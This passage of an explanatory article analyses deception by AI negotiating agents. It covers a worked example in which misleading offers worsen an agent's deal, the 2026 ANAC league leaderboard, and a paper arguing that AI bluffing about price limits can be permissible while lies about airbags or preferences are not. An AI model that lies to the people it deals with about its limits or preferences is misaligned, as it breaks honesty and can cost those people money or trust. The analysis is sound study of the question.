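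Misleading offers can also leave the agent that makes them with a worse deal. Suppose the candidate in the job example faces the employer who cares mostly about money. Remote work matters more to the candidate, so she might keep asking for full remote work while lowering her salary demand from high to middle to low. She could instead keep demanding a high salary and give up remote work in two steps, so that salary seems more important to her. The table assumes that the employer uses the simple frequency model from the section on opponent models, that the candidate's own accuracy is 0.7, and that the employer accepts her third offer.

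| Third offer | Employer's accuracy | Candidate's share of the point | Candidate's advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pattern: low salary, full remote work | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Misleading pattern: high salary, no remote work | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

The candidate gains 0.04 by misleading the employer but loses 0.29 on the deal. The employer might also reject the misleading offer, because accepting it is no better for the employer than no deal. The agent would do better to make misleading offers early, when the other side is likely to reject anything the agent would want, and switch to good trades later. The 2026 rules made this easier to plan because agents knew the number of rounds in advance.

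The rules also made lying less risky than it would be in many markets. Agents met the same opponents several times but could not save information between negotiations, so a misled opponent could not retaliate later. An agent could also earn part of the extra point when the talks failed. A high total therefore doesn't prove that deception improved the agent's deals. To test that, researchers would have to compare the same agent's advantage with and without its misleading offers.

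The leaderboard in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) gives one score per agent, so it doesn't show whether the leaders misled their opponents or just bargained well. ChangAgent is first with 5,154 points, followed by AgentNexus_2.0 with 5,092. Snake is third, but it broke the naming rules and isn't among the 32 agents in the official competition. These scores come from a tournament held during the season and aren't the official result, which the organisers announced in Bremen on 20 August 2026.

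### When may an agent mislead?

*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* argues that a false statement is wrong only if it breaks a trust that the speaker has invited, and so rejects the rule that a negotiating agent should never say anything false. A car dealer who claims that a buyer can't get a car for less than $25,000 invites no trust, because American buyers expect such claims to be bargaining moves. But it is unethical for the dealer to lie that mechanics have recently certified the airbags, because that claim invites the buyer's trust. The paper applies the same test to a chatbot that sells cars.

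The paper also gives three reasons to accept bluffs about the lowest or highest price someone would agree to: bargaining still works when everyone bluffs this way, both sides know the risk and in effect consent to it, and the bluffs tend to leave both sides better off. In one of its examples, an honest dealer states a true minimum of $32,000, and a buyer who takes this for an opening position offers $26,000. The dealer repeats the minimum, and the buyer leaves feeling slighted. A chatbot that can't bluff might lose sales in the same way.

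The example shows that honesty can fail when nobody believes it, but not that bluffing is better. If the buyer can't pay $32,000, no bluff could have led to a deal. If the buyer can, the dealer needs a way to make a true statement credible, which a shop could do by promising everyone fixed prices. Bluffing also causes failures when each side believes the other's false limit and walks away from a deal both would have accepted.

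The paper's economic model raises a further difficulty for its view that lying is permissible when nobody relies on a seller's chatbot. In the model, the chatbot exaggerates until the expected loss from a slightly bigger lie, such as damage to the seller's reputation, equals the weight that buyers give to its words. If nobody relies on the chatbot, that weight is zero and the chatbot gains nothing by lying. A lie is profitable only to the extent that it influences somebody, and the more influence it has, the weaker the claim that nobody trusted the chatbot.

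What buyers expect from software is partly an empirical question. They may trust a chatbot more than a human dealer, even about price. A bluff that is acceptable from the dealer would then be wrong from the chatbot. The paper also suggests that Scandinavian negotiators expect more openness about prices than Americans do, so a chatbot trained on American conversations could behave unethically in Scandinavia. It proposes surveys and recorded negotiations to find out when people feel invited to trust an agent.

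False claims about preferences fall between the paper's two main cases. They don't endanger anyone, as a lie about airbags might, but people often believe them, as those who negotiated with LyingAgent did. The fixed-pie lie is therefore harder to defend under the trust test than a bluff about price. The argument that everyone benefits is also weaker here, since Anna gained exactly what Bart lost in the fruit example.
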